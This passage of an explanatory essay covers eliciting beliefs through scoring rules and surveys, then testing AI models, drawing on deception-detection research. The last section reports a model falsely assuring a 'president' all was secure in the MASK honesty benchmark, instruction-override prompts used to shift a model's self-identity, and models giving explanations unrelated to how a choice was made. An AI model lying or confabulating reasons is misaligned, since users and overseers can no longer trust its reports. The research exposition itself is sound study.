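We can rewrite the right-hand side as:

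1 − p + p² − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is 0 when r = p and negative otherwise, so T earns the most on average by reporting its actual credence. The table gives the payments when T's credence is 0.9.

| Report | Payment if S is strong | Payment if S is weak | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
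| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

If T cares only about its average payment, it will report 0.9 whether the prize for attacking is 8 or 10. So we learn that its opinion of S is the same in both cases, even though its decision about the attack differs.

If we apply the decision-based definition to T's report of 0.9, T has no belief about S's strength. T would report 1 if it saw that S was strong and 0 if it saw that S was weak, and 0.9 matches neither. The same would be true of any T that was not completely certain, much as it was when we added high-stakes decisions to the model. The report is useful only if we have a credence variable to compare it with.

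The rule also gives T little reason to be precise. Rounding 0.9 up to 1 lowers its score by only 0.01 on average. If the city paid up to £10, T would lose an average of 10p by claiming to be certain, and it might accept that loss to appear decisive.

A more serious difficulty is that people don't value money in proportion to its amount. Someone who dislikes risk will move their report towards 0.5, which guarantees a payment of 0.75. For example, if a person with a credence of 0.9 values each payment at its square root, their best report is about 0.83, and a tester would underestimate how sure the person is.

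*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with two other ways of measuring an expert's probability for an event. One uses lotteries, for example by finding what known chance of winning a prize the expert values as much as winning the same prize if the event happens. The other asks the expert to name a price for a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. If the expert values money in proportion to its amount, all three methods recover the expert's actual probability.

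If the expert doesn't value money in proportion to the amount, the lottery method still works, as long as the expert has nothing else at stake in the event. The lottery has only one prize, so it doesn't matter how the expert values sums between zero and that prize. Scoring rules and promissory notes work only approximately in this case, but the error shrinks toward zero as the payments get smaller.

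### Targets with something at stake

The condition that the expert has nothing else at stake is harder to meet. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that we can ignore the way people value money if the payments are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that the expert's fortune, apart from those payments, must also be independent of the event we are asking about.

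The farmer shows why small payments don't help. Suppose that we pay her a few pence under the quadratic scoring rule for reporting the chance of a drought. Each penny is worth nine times as much to her in a drought, so she gives the two cases equal weight:

0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1

Her best report is therefore 0.5, although she thinks the chance is only 0.1. Reducing the payments doesn't change this, because each penny is still worth nine times as much in a drought. The other two methods also give 0.5. As shown above, she would pay 50p for a note that pays £1 in a drought. For the same reason, she would value a small prize paid only in a drought as much as a 50% chance of the same prize whatever the weather.

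This is a particular problem for research on deception, because deceivers often lie about things that matter to the target. Suppose a dealer has convinced a customer that her new car has never been in an accident. If he lied, she will face repair bills and may be short of money. A payment she receives if the car has been in an accident would work as insurance, so she may have reason to report a higher chance of an accident than she believes. The tester would then underestimate how well the lie worked.

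Correcting for this would require knowing what else the person has at stake and how they value money in each case, which is information we lacked from the start. We started paying people for reports because we couldn't infer their values and beliefs from their choices.

### Asking people what they expect

We could also ask people what they believe, without paying them. In his 2004 article, Manski recommends asking people for probabilities and combining their answers with data on their choices, because we can't distinguish expectations from preferences using choices alone.

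Economists were trained to trust what people do and not what they say, but Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, describes how, since about 1990, they have increasingly asked people for the probabilities of events such as losing a job. Numerical questions have an advantage over verbal ones because different people use the same phrase for quite different probabilities. The US General Social Survey, for instance, uses verbal phrases such as "very likely" and "not too likely" when it asks people about losing their job.

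People round the probabilities they state, so an answer of 50% may mean anything from 45% to 55%, or just that they don't know. They may also have no precise probability in mind, and Manski suggests letting them give a range. Finally, people may mix up what they expect with what they want, so an unpaid answer avoids the insurance problem but may still reflect the target's preferences.

People can also answer dishonestly. T might not want anyone to know how strong it thinks S is, and a customer who distrusts a dealer may be too polite to say so in front of him. Asking her in private would help, but the question itself could change her mind. Being asked "How likely is it that this car has been in an accident?" might make her doubt the dealer for the first time, and her answer would then not show what she believed when she agreed to buy the car.

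Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, raise the same concern about research on people's causal beliefs. Asking about every possible connection may alert people to some they had ignored. In one study they review, people described a causal system more accurately by answering a list of questions than by drawing a diagram. The researchers who ran the study suspected that the list had made people consider every connection, in which case the questions themselves partly produced the better answers.

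How much an answer reveals also depends on the form of the question. In another study that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people spent 100 rounds learning how three variables affected one another. They then gave probabilities for what would happen under various interventions and drew the causal connections. The probabilities predicted their choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the probabilities.

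Free-form answers can be even harder to interpret. In a study of what people thought had caused inflation, two research assistants converted written explanations into causal diagrams. They produced identical diagrams for only 51% of the answers. When one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

A tester can check whether a question affects the decision by asking only half of the customers, chosen at random. If those who answer it are less likely to buy the car, the question has probably changed what some of them think. If they buy at the same rate, the question might still have changed their beliefs without affecting their decisions, but the tester has less reason to worry.

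Comparing an answer with a decision can also reveal a problem that we would miss if we had only one of them. Suppose that T reports a credence of 0.9 that S is strong and then attacks. If G is 10, the attack is consistent with the report. If G is 5, T should attack only if its credence is below 0.83, so either its report is inaccurate, it values the outcomes differently from what we assumed, or it has not chosen its best option. We couldn't tell which of these is true from the comparison alone.

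### When the target is an AI model

Repeating a test is easier with an AI model than with a person, but the model also has to interpret whatever the tester shows it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is often unclear whether a new context has changed a model's beliefs or just prompted it to play a role. They studied models as possible deceivers, but the problem also affects tests of a model that someone else may have deceived.

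One of their examples comes from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the president's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.

Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would be likely to encounter prompts like those in MASK in real use. Three rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. The question may have made the models more suspicious, so their answers don't prove that they had noticed anything odd beforehand. But when the researchers told a model in one of these scenarios that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always dropped the character.

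Another prompt seemed to have a deeper effect. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and it gave up this claim only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts designed to override its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers think that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably did change what it believed about itself.

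Suppose that T is a language model playing the war game. To find out what T would do if it observed that S is weak, a tester adds a sentence saying so to its prompt. T might take this as a fact about the game or as a cue to play a general who thinks S is weak, and it might attack in either case. The decision-based definition would treat the two cases the same way. If T's original decision was a response to a fact but the comparison decisions were part of a performance, the comparison decisions might not be a good guide to what T believed.

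The options a model has can also make its decision misleading. In another example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that a correct answer will help them make a bioweapon. The user also asks for only a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A tester who recorded only the letter might have concluded that the model believed the wrong answer. The explanation suggests that the model was trying to refuse while also following the format instruction.

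For an ordinary belief, Smith and colleagues think it is often enough to question the model and check that its answers stay consistent when the wording changes. This is less reliable when the model may be keeping up a lie. A target T usually has less reason to lie about its beliefs than a suspected deceiver S does, so questioning may work better for T, though the timing of the questions still matters.

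*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that a model's later report need not reveal an earlier state. In one experiment, Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from a list of ten options and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten.

The text the model had processed before the question was identical in every run, and for a model of this kind that text determines its state. The model therefore could not have secretly chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another before it was asked. The difference arose only when it produced the answer.

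The models could stick to a secret choice when the conversation contained one. When the prompt specified option 8 as the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability. When Shkolnikov let a model choose at random and then included the result in the conversation, its later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time. Its explanations matched the choice too, so a model can explain a choice with a reason that played no part in making it.

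If a model holds back and we then ask whether it thought S was strong, it may say yes because holding back suggests that answer. It is better to copy the conversation just before the decision, then ask for a credence in one copy and a decision in the other, so that the decision can't influence the credence. This isn't possible with a person. The question about credence is still new text and may change the model's state, but the tester can try several wordings and see how much the answers vary.

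Chance may also affect the decision itself, because language models usually select their words partly at random. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models were given a factual record and favoured the true answer to a question about it. When the selection method could still produce the false answer, it did so about one time in five. Similarly, a T that gives an 80% probability to holding back will attack in one run out of five. Applying the definition to each run separately may imply that in most runs T believes S is strong and in the others T believes S is weak, although T was in the same state before every decision.

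A tester with access to the model's probabilities can use those instead of a single decision. The definition then needs some adjustment, because T's actual probability of holding back will rarely be exactly what it would be if T saw that S was strong. If the actual probability is 80% and it would be 97% if T saw that S was strong, someone has to decide whether 80% is close enough to count as believing that S is strong.
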